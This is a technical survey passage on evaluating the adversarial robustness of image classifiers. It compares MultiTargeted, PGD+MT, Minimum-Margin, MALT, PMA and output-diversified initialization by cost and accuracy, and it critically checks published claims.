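Real perturbation balls have no such corners, but a curved network can create similar dead ends. The tester then pays for dividing the budget. Suppose only one of nine wrong classes is reachable, one margin-loss run finds the error with probability p, and one run aimed at the right class finds it with probability q. For the same number of runs, MultiTargeted aims only a ninth of them at that class, so it has the better chance when

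q > 1 − (1 − p)⁹

If a single PGD run finds an error with probability p = 0.01, a run aimed at the one reachable wrong class needs a success probability q of only 9% for MultiTargeted to match PGD with the same number of runs. If p = 0.1, q must be 61%. MultiTargeted is therefore most useful for errors that PGD almost never finds, provided that the target class's logit difference is much easier to maximize than the margin loss. On a linear model, q is 1. If several wrong classes are reachable, more of the runs can succeed, so the required q is lower.

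### Results at equal cost

Gowal and colleagues ran both attacks with 1,000 steps per run on the Mądry and TRADES models and on two MNIST models that they had adversarially trained themselves.

| Model | Runs per image | PGD | MultiTargeted | Further errors with MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 180 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 46 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 180 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 63 |
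| Mądry, MNIST | 180 | 88.49% | 88.89% | −40 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 1,800 | 88.21% | 88.43% | −22 |
| Gowal, MNIST, same size as Mądry's | 180 | 91.98% | 92.96% | −98 |
| Gowal, MNIST, small | 180 | 74.13% | 73.56% | 57 |

On the CIFAR-10 models, the gains are about half a percentage point. That is small compared with the effect of tuning a poor attack, but 180 long runs of a tuned attack had missed these errors. Gowal and colleagues also report that on Mądry's model, a single MultiTargeted restart per class (nine runs in all) was more effective than hundreds of restarts of PGD. They found the same on the TRADES model and two other CIFAR-10 models.

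On MNIST, MultiTargeted did worse than PGD on the two larger models and better on the small one, which behaves more linearly. More runs narrowed the gap. With 180 restarts per class, nine times as many runs as PGD's 180, it reached 88.45% on Mądry's model and 92.05% on the model of the same size, almost the same as PGD's results. This is roughly what one would expect if aiming at the right class made a run no more likely to succeed and the runs aimed at the other eight classes were mostly wasted.

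Attacks from outside this comparison give similar robust accuracies on CIFAR-10. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists 53.08% for the TRADES model under AutoAttack, one more correctly classified image than under MultiTargeted alone. For Mądry's CIFAR-10 model it lists 44.04%, though possibly for different released parameters. Given this agreement, the 0.63-point gain on TRADES is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of Gowal and colleagues' implementation.

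Many other published comparisons give MultiTargeted more computation than PGD. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) compares one 10-step PGD run with a MultiTargeted attack of 20 steps per class, which takes 18 times as many gradient evaluations when there are nine targets. Accuracy was usually 1 to 5 points lower under MultiTargeted, but some of this difference must come from the longer runs and the extra starting points. On one adversarially trained MNIST model, accuracy was 97.21% under PGD and 97.23% under MultiTargeted, so the larger budget did not help. MultiTargeted does not repeat PGD's run, so it can miss errors that PGD finds with far less computation.

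### When the choice of attack changes which model looks better

Xie and colleagues released two classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. One was a standard 152-layer network, and the other was a variant with "denoise" blocks, which filter the network's internal signals. Gowal and colleagues attacked both models on the first 1,000 test images with an ε of 16/255. The denoise model looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two looked about equally robust under MultiTargeted with the same amount of computation.

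*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens et al., 2019) reports results for the same two models. Under PGD on the margin loss with 20 restarts, the denoise model kept 7.5% accuracy and the standard model 6.3%. The denoise model's apparent advantage, which MultiTargeted removed, was only 12 images in 1,000 and so was already weak evidence of greater robustness.

Gowal and colleagues suggest, consistent with their simulation, that the denoise model may have fewer reachable wrong classes per image. Ordinary PGD would then have more trouble finding them and would overstate the model's robustness. Xie and colleagues had tested the models with attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, and the denoise model resisted these better. In Qin and colleagues' version of that test, the attacks succeeded on 38% of images for the denoise model and 40% for the standard one. The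 two tests do not contradict each other, because a model can resist attacks towards random classes better than another and still have a similar number of images on which some attack succeeds.

Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show a larger change in ranking. They proposed the local linearity regularizer, a training method that penalizes deviations of the loss from a linear approximation near each training image. They trained networks of the same design with several methods and attacked each one with both PGD on the margin loss and MultiTargeted, at ε = 8/255.

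| Training method | Accuracy without attack | PGD on the margin loss | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| Local linearity regularizer | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |

Adversarial training ranked first of the three under PGD but last under MultiTargeted. Both attacks used 200 steps, but PGD had 20 restarts in total while MultiTargeted had 20 for each wrong class, or nine times as many runs. Extra PGD runs achieved little on other CIFAR-10 models, so they probably would not have closed the gap of 547 images, but Qin and colleagues did not test this.

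They suggest that the large drop may be a sign of some gradient masking under standard adversarial training. The smaller drop for their own method is plausible because their training makes the loss itself nearly linear, and a linear loss has only one peak. A model with linear logits can still have a margin loss with several peaks, as in the one-pixel example.

### MultiTargeted and PGD+MT are different attacks

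Gowal and colleagues also built PGD+MT, which adds the margin loss to the cycle. On a ten-class dataset, it uses nine logit differences and the margin loss in turn, so for the same number of restarts per loss it takes 11% more computation than MultiTargeted alone.

In their abstract, Gowal and colleagues attribute two often-quoted results to MultiTargeted: 44.03% on Mądry's CIFAR-10 model and 88.36% on his MNIST model. Their detailed results show that both came from PGD+MT, while MultiTargeted alone reached 44.05% and 88.43%. On the TRADES model, both attacks reached 53.07%.

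The difference of two images on CIFAR-10 hardly matters, but the difference on MNIST affects the claim that the attack ranked first on the public leaderboard. The best earlier entry, the Interval Attack of Wang and colleagues, stood at 88.42%, and MultiTargeted alone would have fallen one image short of it. PGD+MT reached 88.36% with 2,000 runs, but ordinary PGD did better than all three, reaching 88.21% with 1,800 long runs. The leaderboard position is therefore no evidence that targeting helps on that model.

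Gowal and colleagues also pooled the results, counting an image as an error if PGD, MultiTargeted or PGD+MT made the model misclassify it. PGD and MultiTargeted on their own missed very different numbers of these errors.

| Model | Accuracy after all three attacks | Errors missed by PGD | Errors missed by MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.03% | 48 | 2 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 53.05% | 65 | 2 |
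| Mądry, MNIST | 88.18% | 3 | 25 |

On CIFAR-10, MultiTargeted also found almost every error that PGD found. Adding the margin loss gains little if the tester knows that a model behaves this way. For an unfamiliar model, it is worth the 11% more computation because targeting alone may do badly, although on Mądry's MNIST model the combination still missed 18 of the pooled errors.

Losses can also alternate within a run instead of between runs. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) divides each run into stages with different losses. Pairing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points more than single-loss runs did. The runs started from the unperturbed image, without random restarts, so the result shows that changing the loss can move a run off a local maximum, but not how much of the gain would remain with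 many restarts.

Later evaluations more often run MultiTargeted after other attacks. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) first ran AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with two different losses, and then ran MultiTargeted with 200 steps and 10 restarts. They measured robust accuracies of 53.38% and 59.47% on two published CIFAR-10 models, compared with 53.42% and 59.53% under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists 11 CIFAR-10 models for which adding MultiTargeted lowered AutoAttack's result, by 1 to 13 images. On such models, MultiTargeted therefore improves little on a strong ensemble, and its larger gains are over repeated runs of a single loss.

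### When to use it and how it fails

MultiTargeted is a good choice when a model has few classes, was trained to be robust on natural images, and more restarts of ordinary PGD no longer help. It needs little tuning, and covering the classes of CIFAR-10 once takes only nine runs. It also avoids the rounding problem that stopped PGD on networks with very large logits. The gradient of a logit difference does not shrink as the classifier becomes more confident, so dividing all the logits by a constant leaves its sign unchanged.

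It offers no protection against other kinds of gradient masking, because every run still follows the model's own gradients.

The theorem suggests how to recognize models on which the attack does badly. On a locally linear model, all restarts aimed at the same class end at the same value of its logit difference, so a second restart finds nothing new. A tester can save and compare the final values from each restart without further gradient evaluations. If they differ widely between restarts even after the runs have levelled off, the logit difference has several local maxima. Accuracy will then tend to keep falling as the number of restarts per class grows, as it did on Mądry's MNIST model, where going from 20 to 180 restarts per class found 44 more errors. The tester should then give ordinary PGD the same total budget and compare which images each attack breaks. If PGD breaks images that MultiTargeted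 missed, the accuracy measured by targeting alone is too high, and further runs on the margin loss are likely to be the better use of the remaining budget.

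## Choosing which classes to attack when there are many

Attacking each wrong class once takes nine runs per image on CIFAR-10 but 999 on ImageNet. At 100 steps per run, one ImageNet image would need 99,900 gradient evaluations, and a test set of 5,000 images would need about 500 million. Testers therefore attack only a few classes per image, usually three to nine. If a perturbation can reach only one wrong class and that class is not among those attacked, the image will probably count as robust.

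Targeting a badly chosen class can work worse than using no target. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, attacked a standard 50-layer ImageNet network with two methods that use the classifier's outputs but not its gradients. SimBA changes one frequency component of the image at a time, and Square Attack changes random square patches. When the attacks only lowered the probability of the true class, SimBA succeeded on 43% of images and Square Attack on 81%. When they targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, the success rates were only 14% and 53%.

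### The classes with the highest logits

The usual rule is to attack the T wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. These classes have the smallest logit gaps (the true class's logit minus the wrong class's). Ranking them needs no extra forward pass, because the tester has already computed the logits to check that the original image is classified correctly. Gowal and colleagues mentioned this shortcut when they proposed MultiTargeted. AutoAttack uses it with T = 9 for its targeted runs, whether the dataset has ten classes or a thousand.

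On standard networks, the highest-ranked wrong class is a good target. Tariolle and Yger compared targeting it from the start with first running the attack untargeted and then fixing the target as whichever wrong class was leading. SimBA succeeded on 79% of images with the first method and 80% with the second. Square Attack succeeded on 96% with both, although switching after only five untargeted steps raised this to 99%.

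On two adversarially trained networks, targeting made no significant difference, even when the target was the class that an earlier untargeted run had reached. But the experiment used only 50 images per network and one target per image, so it doesn't show how far down the ranking of classes a tester should go.

### Attacking in order and stopping at the first success

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, combined the ranking with early stopping. They call the selection method STARS, for sequential target ranking selection. It works as follows:

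1. Rank the wrong classes by their predicted probability on the original image, which gives the same order as the logits.
2. Run PGD on the logit difference of the first class, halving the step size at set checkpoints if progress has stalled.
3. Stop if the run finds an error. Otherwise attack the next class, until T classes have failed.

MultiTargeted also stops at the first success, but the ranking makes an early success more likely. On CIFAR-10, attacking three classes took 34% of the computing time needed for all nine, and stopping early reduced this to 24%. On CIFAR-100, three classes took 3.1% of the time needed for all 99, and stopping early reduced this to 1.5%. Early stopping helped more on CIFAR-100 because the attack succeeded on about three quarters of the images, compared with about half on CIFAR-10.

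Gao and colleagues also tried ranking the classes on an image that a quick attack had perturbed. The robust accuracies below are for small adversarially trained networks, attacked with 20 fixed steps per class.

| Classes attacked | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, ranked on the original image | 48.23% | 23.92% |
| 3, ranked after one FGSM step | 48.05% | 23.63% |
| 3, ranked after 20 PGD steps | 47.92% | 23.57% |
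| 9 | 47.81% | 23.51% |

They considered the improvement limited and recommended ranking on the original image, but their figures support re-ranking more strongly than that. On CIFAR-100, attacking three classes instead of nine misses 41 errors, and re-ranking after a single FGSM step recovers 29 of them. The step takes one gradient evaluation, while six more runs take up to 120.

Attacking more than nine classes seems to add almost no successes on this CIFAR-100 model. Three classes produced 7,608 successes, which Gao and colleagues report is 99.49% of the number from all 99. The total for all 99 is therefore about 7,650, and nine classes produced 7,649. These totals include images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack, so the 99.49% figure makes a small selection of classes look more complete than it is.

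### How much Minimum-Margin gains, and at what cost

The full Minimum-Margin attack combines STARS with the logit difference and the adaptive step size. To justify the loss, Gao and colleagues compared three versions of 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10. Cross-entropy succeeded on 48.27% of images, the margin loss on 49.13%, and a separate run for each wrong class on 51.36%. Separate targets beat the margin loss by a similar amount on the other datasets, between 1.8 and 2.5 percentage points. The gap stayed close to two points on CIFAR-10 when the researchers varied the size and number of steps.

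However, attacking each class separately allowed up to nine runs per image on CIFAR-10, while the other two losses had one each. Some of the two-point difference must therefore come from the extra runs.

The most quoted claim about the attack is that it performs comparably to AutoAttack in 3% of the time. The measurements for the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks are:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Time | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Time |
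|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.14% | 60 s | 26.45% | 60 s |
| Minimum-Margin, 3 classes, 20 steps | 46.69% | 126 s | 22.98% | 91 s |
| Minimum-Margin, 5 classes, 20 steps | 46.34% | 182 s | 22.72% | 137 s |
| Minimum-Margin, 9 classes, 100 steps | 46.11% | 1,421 s | 22.53% | 746 s |
| AutoAttack, untargeted version | 46.43% | 3,885 s | 23.07% | 2,187 s |
| AutoAttack, targeted version | 46.12% | 5,970 s | 22.53% | 2,967 s |

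The 3% figure is for attacking three classes on CIFAR-10, which leaves 26 more images correctly classified than the untargeted version of AutoAttack does. Attacking five classes takes 5% of the time and does slightly better than that version. Matching AutoAttack's stronger version, which includes targeted runs, took nine classes with 100 steps each, or about a quarter of that version's time. This is still a large saving, but the fraction of time is about eight times the headline 3%.

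The table also shows that step size can matter more than the number of classes. With three classes, switching from the original fixed steps to the adaptive step size lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 48.23% to 46.69%, which is 154 more errors. Going from three classes to nine with the original fixed steps added only 42 errors. Most of the 154 came from taking longer steps. The original steps were 0.003, less than one brightness level, and lengthening them to two levels alone lowered accuracy to 46.92%.

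### Dividing the gap by the gradient

A class with a small logit gap can still be hard to reach, because some gaps close much faster than others as the image changes. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) therefore rank classes by their estimated distance from the image. MALT stands for mesoscopic almost linearity targeting, where "mesoscopic" refers to the typical distance between an image and its nearest adversarial example. They expect a network to be nearly linear over that distance.

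The rule is exact for a linear classifier. Let g(t) be the gap of wrong class t on the original image, and let a(t) be the gradient of its logit difference. After a perturbation δ, the gap is

g(t) − a(t) · δ

The perturbation reaches the decision boundary between class t and the true class when this is zero. For a perturbation of a given Euclidean length, the product a(t) · δ is largest when δ points along the gradient, and it then equals the length of the gradient times the length of δ. The shortest perturbation that closes the gap therefore has length

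distance to class t = g(t) / ‖a(t)‖₂

where ‖a(t)‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared gradient values. The gap is how far the logit difference has to rise, and the gradient's length is how fast it can rise.

Suppose class A has a gap of 1 and a gradient of length 2, while class B has a gap of 2 and a gradient of length 8. Dividing gap by gradient length gives a distance of 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. Ranking by logits puts A first, although B is half as far away.

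Melamed and colleagues' lemma for this rule has a sign error. They subtract the predicted class's logit from the wrong class's, which makes the ratio negative for every wrong class, and then select the smallest ratio. In the example the ratios are −0.5 and −0.25, so this rule picks A, the farther class, when it should pick the class whose ratio is closest to zero. The perturbation in the lemma also points away from the boundary and needs the opposite sign. The lemma also omits the linear model's constant terms, which are part of the gap. Their algorithm uses the network's complete logits, so it ranks the classes correctly if it sorts the scores from highest to lowest.

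### The norm should match the perturbation ball

The Euclidean distance is the right measure when the tester limits a perturbation's Euclidean length. Melamed and colleagues tested MALT in the usual perturbation ball, where a linear logit difference can rise by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values. The smallest ε that reaches class t is therefore

g(t) / ‖a(t)‖₁

where ‖a(t)‖₁ is that sum. The two norms can rank classes differently. In this example, class C has a gradient of 4 at one pixel and zero elsewhere, and class D has a gradient of 1 at each of nine pixels.

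| Class | Gap | ‖a‖₂ | Gap / ‖a‖₂ | ‖a‖₁ | Gap / ‖a‖₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 9 | 0.11 |

MALT attacks C first, but with ε = 0.15 only D is reachable. The two rankings agree if the gradients for all classes are spread over the pixels to a similar degree, which may be roughly true for many images. Still, a tester can use the second formula without computing any extra gradients, since both norms come from the same ones.

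### How nearly linear the networks are

MALT scores the classes only once, at the original image, so its ranking can be wrong if the gradients change a lot on the way to the boundary. Croce and Hein's boundary attack avoids this by choosing the nearest class again at every step.

Melamed and colleagues measured how much the gradients of two robust networks, one for CIFAR-100 and one for ImageNet, changed as they moved away from test images. The gradients changed very little in random directions and more in the direction of the gradient. The average change was about the same on both datasets, although an ImageNet image has almost 50 times as many values. They take this as support for near-linearity, which in theory should not weaken as the number of inputs grows.

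In one of Melamed and colleagues' harder examples, however, AutoAttack failed and MALT succeeded by targeting the class with the 52nd-highest logit. The logits along this attack's path looked less linear than in their other examples, and they suspect that this is typical of images that are hard to attack. The ranking matters most for these images, because almost any reasonable ranking works on the easy ones.

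They also prove a form of near-linearity, but only for two-layer networks trained on data in a low-dimensional subspace, and only for perturbations at right angles to that subspace. These networks have a single output, so there is no set of wrong classes to rank.

### What MALT finds

For each image, MALT takes the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and scores them, which requires 100 gradients. It then attacks the nine best-scoring classes with AutoPGD, using 100 steps per class. On one ImageNet model, scoring all the wrong classes instead of only 100 gave exactly the same robust accuracy.

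Melamed and colleagues count both forward passes, which compute the logits, and backward passes, which compute a gradient. When no run succeeds, MALT needs 1,900 passes per image and AutoAttack needs 9,727. In their timings, MALT was about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100.

MALT is faster than AutoAttack mostly because it omits Square Attack, which uses no gradients but makes 5,000 forward passes, more than half of AutoAttack's total. MALT also computes fewer gradients, 1,000 compared with AutoAttack's 1,900. The new ranking adds to the computation, because nine AutoPGD runs on the classes with the highest logits would need only 900 gradients. With those 100 extra gradients, the attack can find errors in classes that the logit ranking leaves out.

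Such errors exist, but they are rare across whole test sets. Melamed and colleagues discuss two ImageNet examples in detail. One is the image with the class ranked 52nd, and in the other MALT succeeded with the class ranked 18th. AutoAttack's targeted runs don't target either class. The ImageNet results below come from 5,000 images with ε = 4/255, so one image is 0.02 percentage points.

| ImageNet model | Accuracy without attack | AutoAttack | MALT | Further errors with MALT |
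|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Swin-L | 79.18% | 59.90% | 59.84% | 3 |
| Liu, ConvNeXt-L | 78.20% | 58.88% | 58.82% | 3 |
| Singh, ConvNeXt-L | 77.02% | 57.96% | 57.94% | 1 |
| Liu, Swin-B | 76.22% | 56.56% | 56.54% | 1 |
| Singh, ConvNeXt-B | 76.00% | 56.52% | 56.48% | 2 |

On four CIFAR-100 models, MALT found between zero and seven more errors than AutoAttack among 10,000 images. AutoPGD's results vary slightly between runs, so Melamed and colleagues ran MALT five times on each model and reported the best result. For AutoAttack, they used the values published by RobustBench.

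Melamed and colleagues also report that MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack had broken. They claim in one version of their abstract that MALT matches "all" of AutoAttack's successes, but leave out "all" in the conference version. On CIFAR-100 the claim rests on the best of five runs, so a single run of MALT may miss some of those images.

To isolate the effect of the ranking, they ran AutoPGD on Swin-L with the nine classes each method chose. MALT's first choice was the successful class more often, and MALT broke more images in total. The attack used on each class also mattered. With MALT's ranking unchanged, replacing AutoPGD with Croce and Hein's boundary attack raised accuracy on Swin-L from 59.84% to 60.64%, which means 40 fewer images were broken. That difference is far larger than any gain over AutoAttack in the table.

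### Leaving the choice of class to the loss

Another way to save computation is to make a single untargeted run less likely to follow the wrong class. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, do this with the probability margin:

probability margin = (highest probability among the wrong classes) − (probability of the true class)

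Like the ordinary margin loss, this loss is above zero exactly when the classifier is wrong, but its gradient also depends on the other classes. Suppose the true class has probability 0.6, the leading wrong class 0.2 and a third class 0.1. The gradient weights on their logits are −0.36, +0.28 and +0.04, so the attack also raises the third class's logit a little. Near the boundary, with probabilities of 0.41, 0.40 and 0.10, the weights are about −0.406, +0.404 and +0.001, almost entirely on the two leading classes. With the ordinary margin loss, the weights are always −1, +1 and 0.

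The probability margin attack (PMA) uses this loss in a run of 100 steps. When there is only one run, the first 25 steps only lower the probability of the true class, and the rest increase the probability margin. Lowering that probability gives the same sign steps as raising the cross-entropy, so PMA in effect starts with cross-entropy and then switches to the probability margin. In each stage, the step size starts at 2ε and falls to zero.

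A stronger version, PMA+, adds nine targeted AutoPGD runs. Xie and colleagues compared these attacks on 29 of the most robust models on RobustBench, including the three below.

| Attack | Steps per image | CIFAR-10, Wang, 70 layers | CIFAR-100, Wang, 28 layers | ImageNet, Liu, Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 73.60% | 44.09% | 59.47% |
| PGD, margin loss | 100 | 71.56% | 39.62% | 59.31% |
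| PGD, probability margin | 100 | 71.34% | 39.47% | 57.97% |
| PMA | 100 | 70.67% | 38.92% | 57.35% |
| PMA+ | 1,000 | 70.61% | 38.77% | 57.20% |
| AutoAttack | 4,900 | 70.70% | 38.79% | 57.26% |

The probability margin helped most on ImageNet, where it lowered accuracy by 1.22 points more on average than the best of the other losses. This fits the idea that an untargeted run is more likely to settle on a poor class when there are 999 wrong classes. PMA took about 3% of AutoAttack's running time and came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack's result on every model.

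Probabilities lose their advantage when the target class is fixed. Gao and colleagues had already tried the difference between two classes' probabilities as a targeted loss on CIFAR-10. It succeeded on 5,172 images, compared with 5,219 for the plain logit difference. Their runs had only 20 short steps, so the 47-image deficit may not carry over to longer attacks. Xie and colleagues tried three losses for the targeted runs they added to PMA, and the results on ten CIFAR-10 models differed by no more than six images. The probability margin therefore seems useful mainly before the run has settled on a class.

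On networks with very large logits, a tester should still use logit differences, because rounding can stop an attack that uses the probability margin, just as it does with cross-entropy.

### Ranking classes or adding an untargeted run

Xie and colleagues did not run MALT, but they attacked the same four CIFAR-100 models, which allows a rough comparison at an equal number of gradient computations. MALT uses about 100 gradients for ranking and 900 for targeted runs, while PMA+ uses 100 for an untargeted run and 900 for targeted ones.

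| CIFAR-100 model | MALT | PMA+ | AutoAttack, from Melamed and colleagues | AutoAttack, from Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, 28 layers | 38.79% | 38.77% | 38.83% | 38.79% |
| Wang, 70 layers | 42.66% | 42.63% | 42.67% | 42.68% |
| Cui, 28 layers | 39.18% | 39.17% | 39.18% | 39.20% |
| Gowal, 70 layers | 36.81% | 36.85% | 36.88% | 36.89% |

PMA+ found one to three more errors on three of the models, and MALT found four more on the other. AutoAttack's result for the same model differs by up to four images between the two papers, and only MALT's seven-image gain on the Gowal model is clearly larger than that difference. On CIFAR-100, the extra 100 gradients therefore seem about equally useful in both attacks, even though MALT's figures are the best of five runs. The ImageNet results can't be compared this way, because the two groups measured different accuracies for some models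 even without an attack.

Targeted attacks are still worth running after a strong untargeted one. Xie and colleagues added each of 16 other attacks to PMA, an untargeted attack, on ten CIFAR-10 models. A targeted version of AutoPGD found the most additional errors on every model, up to 52.

Attacking even nine classes per image can take too long on very large test sets. Xie and colleagues assembled a million unlabelled web images and counted an attack as successful if it changed the classifier's original answer. On a sample of 10,000, AutoAttack took 22,328 seconds for one ImageNet model and PMA took 718. At that rate, the full set would take about 26 days with AutoAttack and 20 hours with PMA. PMA's success rate on the sample was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points lower than AutoAttack's, depending on the model, while the rate for PGD on the cross-entropy was 3.5 to 12.8 points lower. A tester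 with this many images can run PMA on all of them, then attack nine classes separately on a random sample of the images PMA failed to break, to estimate how many errors it missed.

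## Choosing starting points that differ in the model's outputs

Targeting a wrong class changes the loss, but each run still starts at a random point. A tester can also keep the loss and choose the starting points more carefully. Two random points in the perturbation ball differ at nearly every pixel, yet a robust classifier gives them almost the same logits. Restarts from such points often begin with the same highest-scoring wrong class and move towards the same maximum of the loss. Tashiro and colleagues proposed output-diversified initialization (ODI), which spreads the starting points out in logit space instead of pixel space.

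### Why random noise barely changes the logits

Suppose one logit depends linearly on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and every value has a weight of the same size a, some positive and some negative. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the changes add up and the logit rises by 3,072 · ε · a. Uniform noise moves each pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε, so most of the changes cancel. The standard deviation of their total is

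ε · a · √(3,072 / 3) = 32 · ε · a

or about 1% of the aligned change. The percentage is higher if a few pixels carry most of the weight, and lower for larger images. Adversarial training limits even the aligned change, which leaves very little for noise to do.

Tashiro and colleagues measured the effect on a CIFAR-10 classifier they had trained adversarially. For each of 100 images, they generated ten starting points with each method and computed the average pairwise distance between their logits. The distance was 0.38 with uniform noise and 6.41 with ODI, about 17 times as large. Adding two steps of ordinary PGD after the noise raised the distance only to 0.43, because every run increases the same loss and so changes the logits in much the same way.

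### How ODI works

For each restart, the tester does the following:

1. Draw a uniformly random point in the perturbation ball.
2. Draw a weight w(i) for every class i, uniformly between −1 and 1.
3. Compute the gradient of the weighted sum of logits, w(1)z(1) + w(2)z(2) + …, and move every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Project the result back into the ball.
4. Repeat step 3 once with the same weights.
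5. Run PGD on the usual loss from the resulting point.

ODI's two steps of size ε add up to the full width of each pixel's allowed range, so if the gradient's signs stay the same for both steps, the run starts from a corner of the ball. Each step takes one gradient evaluation, so ODI adds two evaluations to each run.

The weights are drawn without regard to which class is the true one, so a draw may give the true class a large positive weight. In that case, the two steps raise the classifier's confidence in the correct class. MultiTargeted corresponds to weights of 1 for the target class, −1 for the true class and 0 for the rest.

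### One draw for three classes

In this linear example, u and v are the changes to two pixels, from −1 to 1 in units of ε, and class 0 is the true class:

z(0) = 2 + 0.2v

z(1) = 1.2 + 0.4u

z(2) = −1.4 − 3.3u − 0.1v

Class 1 never scores higher than class 0. Class 2 scores higher than class 0 only near the corner (−1, −1), and it scores far lower over most of the ball.

Suppose the random point is (0.3, −0.2) and the weights are 0.5, −0.6 and 0.7. The weighted sum changes by −0.6 · 0.4 − 0.7 · 3.3 = −2.55 per unit of u and by 0.5 · 0.2 − 0.7 · 0.1 = 0.03 per unit of v. Each ODI step therefore lowers u by 1 and raises v by 1. The first step leads to (−0.7, 0.8) and the second, after projection, to (−1, 1).

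| Point | (u, v) | z(0) | z(1) | z(2) | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random point | (0.3, −0.2) | 1.96 | 1.32 | −2.37 | −0.64 |
| PGD directly from there | (1, −1) | 1.8 | 1.6 | −4.6 | −0.2 |
| After two ODI steps | (−1, 1) | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| PGD from the ODI point | (−1, −1) | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 (error) |

PGD on the margin loss fails from the random point because class 1 has the highest logit among the wrong classes there. ODI raises the true class's logit, but it also puts class 2's logit above class 1's, and PGD then finds an adversarial example.

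In this example, PGD finds the error from a uniformly random start about 15% of the time, because class 2 leads class 1 only when u is below about −0.7. ODI succeeds 50% of the time because reversing all three weights reverses the steps, so half of all draws end at u = −1 and half at u = 1. With two restarts, the chances are 28% for uniformly random starts and 75% for ODI. A MultiTargeted run aimed at class 2 would always succeed.

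### Results at equal cost

Tashiro and colleagues compared ordinary PGD with runs that had the same total number of steps but used the first two for ODI. Both attacks maximized the margin loss, with 20 restarts per image. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 models were Mądry's, and the ImageNet model was Xie and colleagues' denoise network, attacked with ε = 4/255.

| Dataset | Steps per run | Random starts | ODI | Further errors with ODI |
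|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40 | 90.31% | 90.21% | 10 in 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 46.06% | 44.45% | 161 in 10,000 |
| ImageNet | 50 | 43.5% | 42.3% | 12 in 1,000 |

Each accuracy is an average of three trials. On CIFAR-10, the trials varied by only about 0.02 points, so chance can't explain the gain. However, Gowal and colleagues had measured a stronger baseline, 45.18%, using tuned PGD with half as many gradient evaluations, though possibly on other released parameters of Mądry's model. ODI's gain over that baseline is 73 images.

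Tashiro and colleagues suggest that ODI helped less on MNIST because that model is closer to linear, so differences between pixels carry over better to the logits. They did not test this explanation. The two-pixel example shows that ODI can help even on a fully linear model.

The number and size of the ODI steps hardly matter. Ten combinations, from 2 steps of size ε to 16 steps of ε/8, gave average accuracies between 44.42% and 44.47% on a CIFAR-10 model. All ten let a pixel cross its whole range, so the test doesn't show what happens with shorter moves.

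### The claimed fifty-fold saving

With tuned settings, ODI lowered accuracy slightly further than the best attacks Gowal and colleagues had reported.

| Model | Attack | Steps × restarts | Gradient evaluations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | ODI, untuned | 20 × 20 | 400 | 44.45% |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | ODI, tuned | 150 × 20 | 3,000 | 44.00% |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | PGD, tuned | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 44.51% |
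| Mądry, MNIST | ODI, tuned | 1,000 × 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 88.13% |
| Mądry, MNIST | PGD, tuned | 1,000 × 1,800 | 1,800,000 | 88.21% |

Tashiro and colleagues compare ODI's 44.00% with a MultiTargeted result of 44.03% and claim that ODI needed 50 times less computation. They list 1,000 steps and 180 restarts for MultiTargeted, which is 180,000 steps in total, or 60 times ODI's 3,000. The 44.03% came from PGD+MT, and if that attack used 20 restarts for each of its ten losses, the ratio is about 67.

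Neither ratio measures how much more efficient ODI is. Gowal and colleagues ran very long attacks to see how low accuracy would go, and found that nine MultiTargeted runs already beat hundreds of ordinary restarts. A shorter version of their attack might have come close to 44.03% with far less computation. The tuned ODI attack also changed the PGD stage, starting with steps of ε and dividing the step size by ten after each third of the run. Tashiro and colleagues don't report a run that combines this schedule with random starts, so their result doesn't separate the effect of the starting points from that of the step sizes.

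With 400 evaluations per image, untuned ODI found about as many errors as tuned PGD did with 180,000. On MNIST, Gowal and colleagues had reduced accuracy to 88.18% by pooling three attacks. Tuned ODI found errors on five more images, but it needed a thousand restarts.

### Six defences tested again

Tashiro and colleagues also attacked six recently published CIFAR-10 defences, with 20 steps per run and ε = 8/255. Four of the papers that introduced these defences had relied on PGD without restarts.

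| Defence | 1 random start | 20 random starts | 20 ODI starts | Further drop with ODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62.63% | 61.93% | 57.43% | 4.50 points |
| B | 61.17% | 60.77% | 59.93% | 0.84 |
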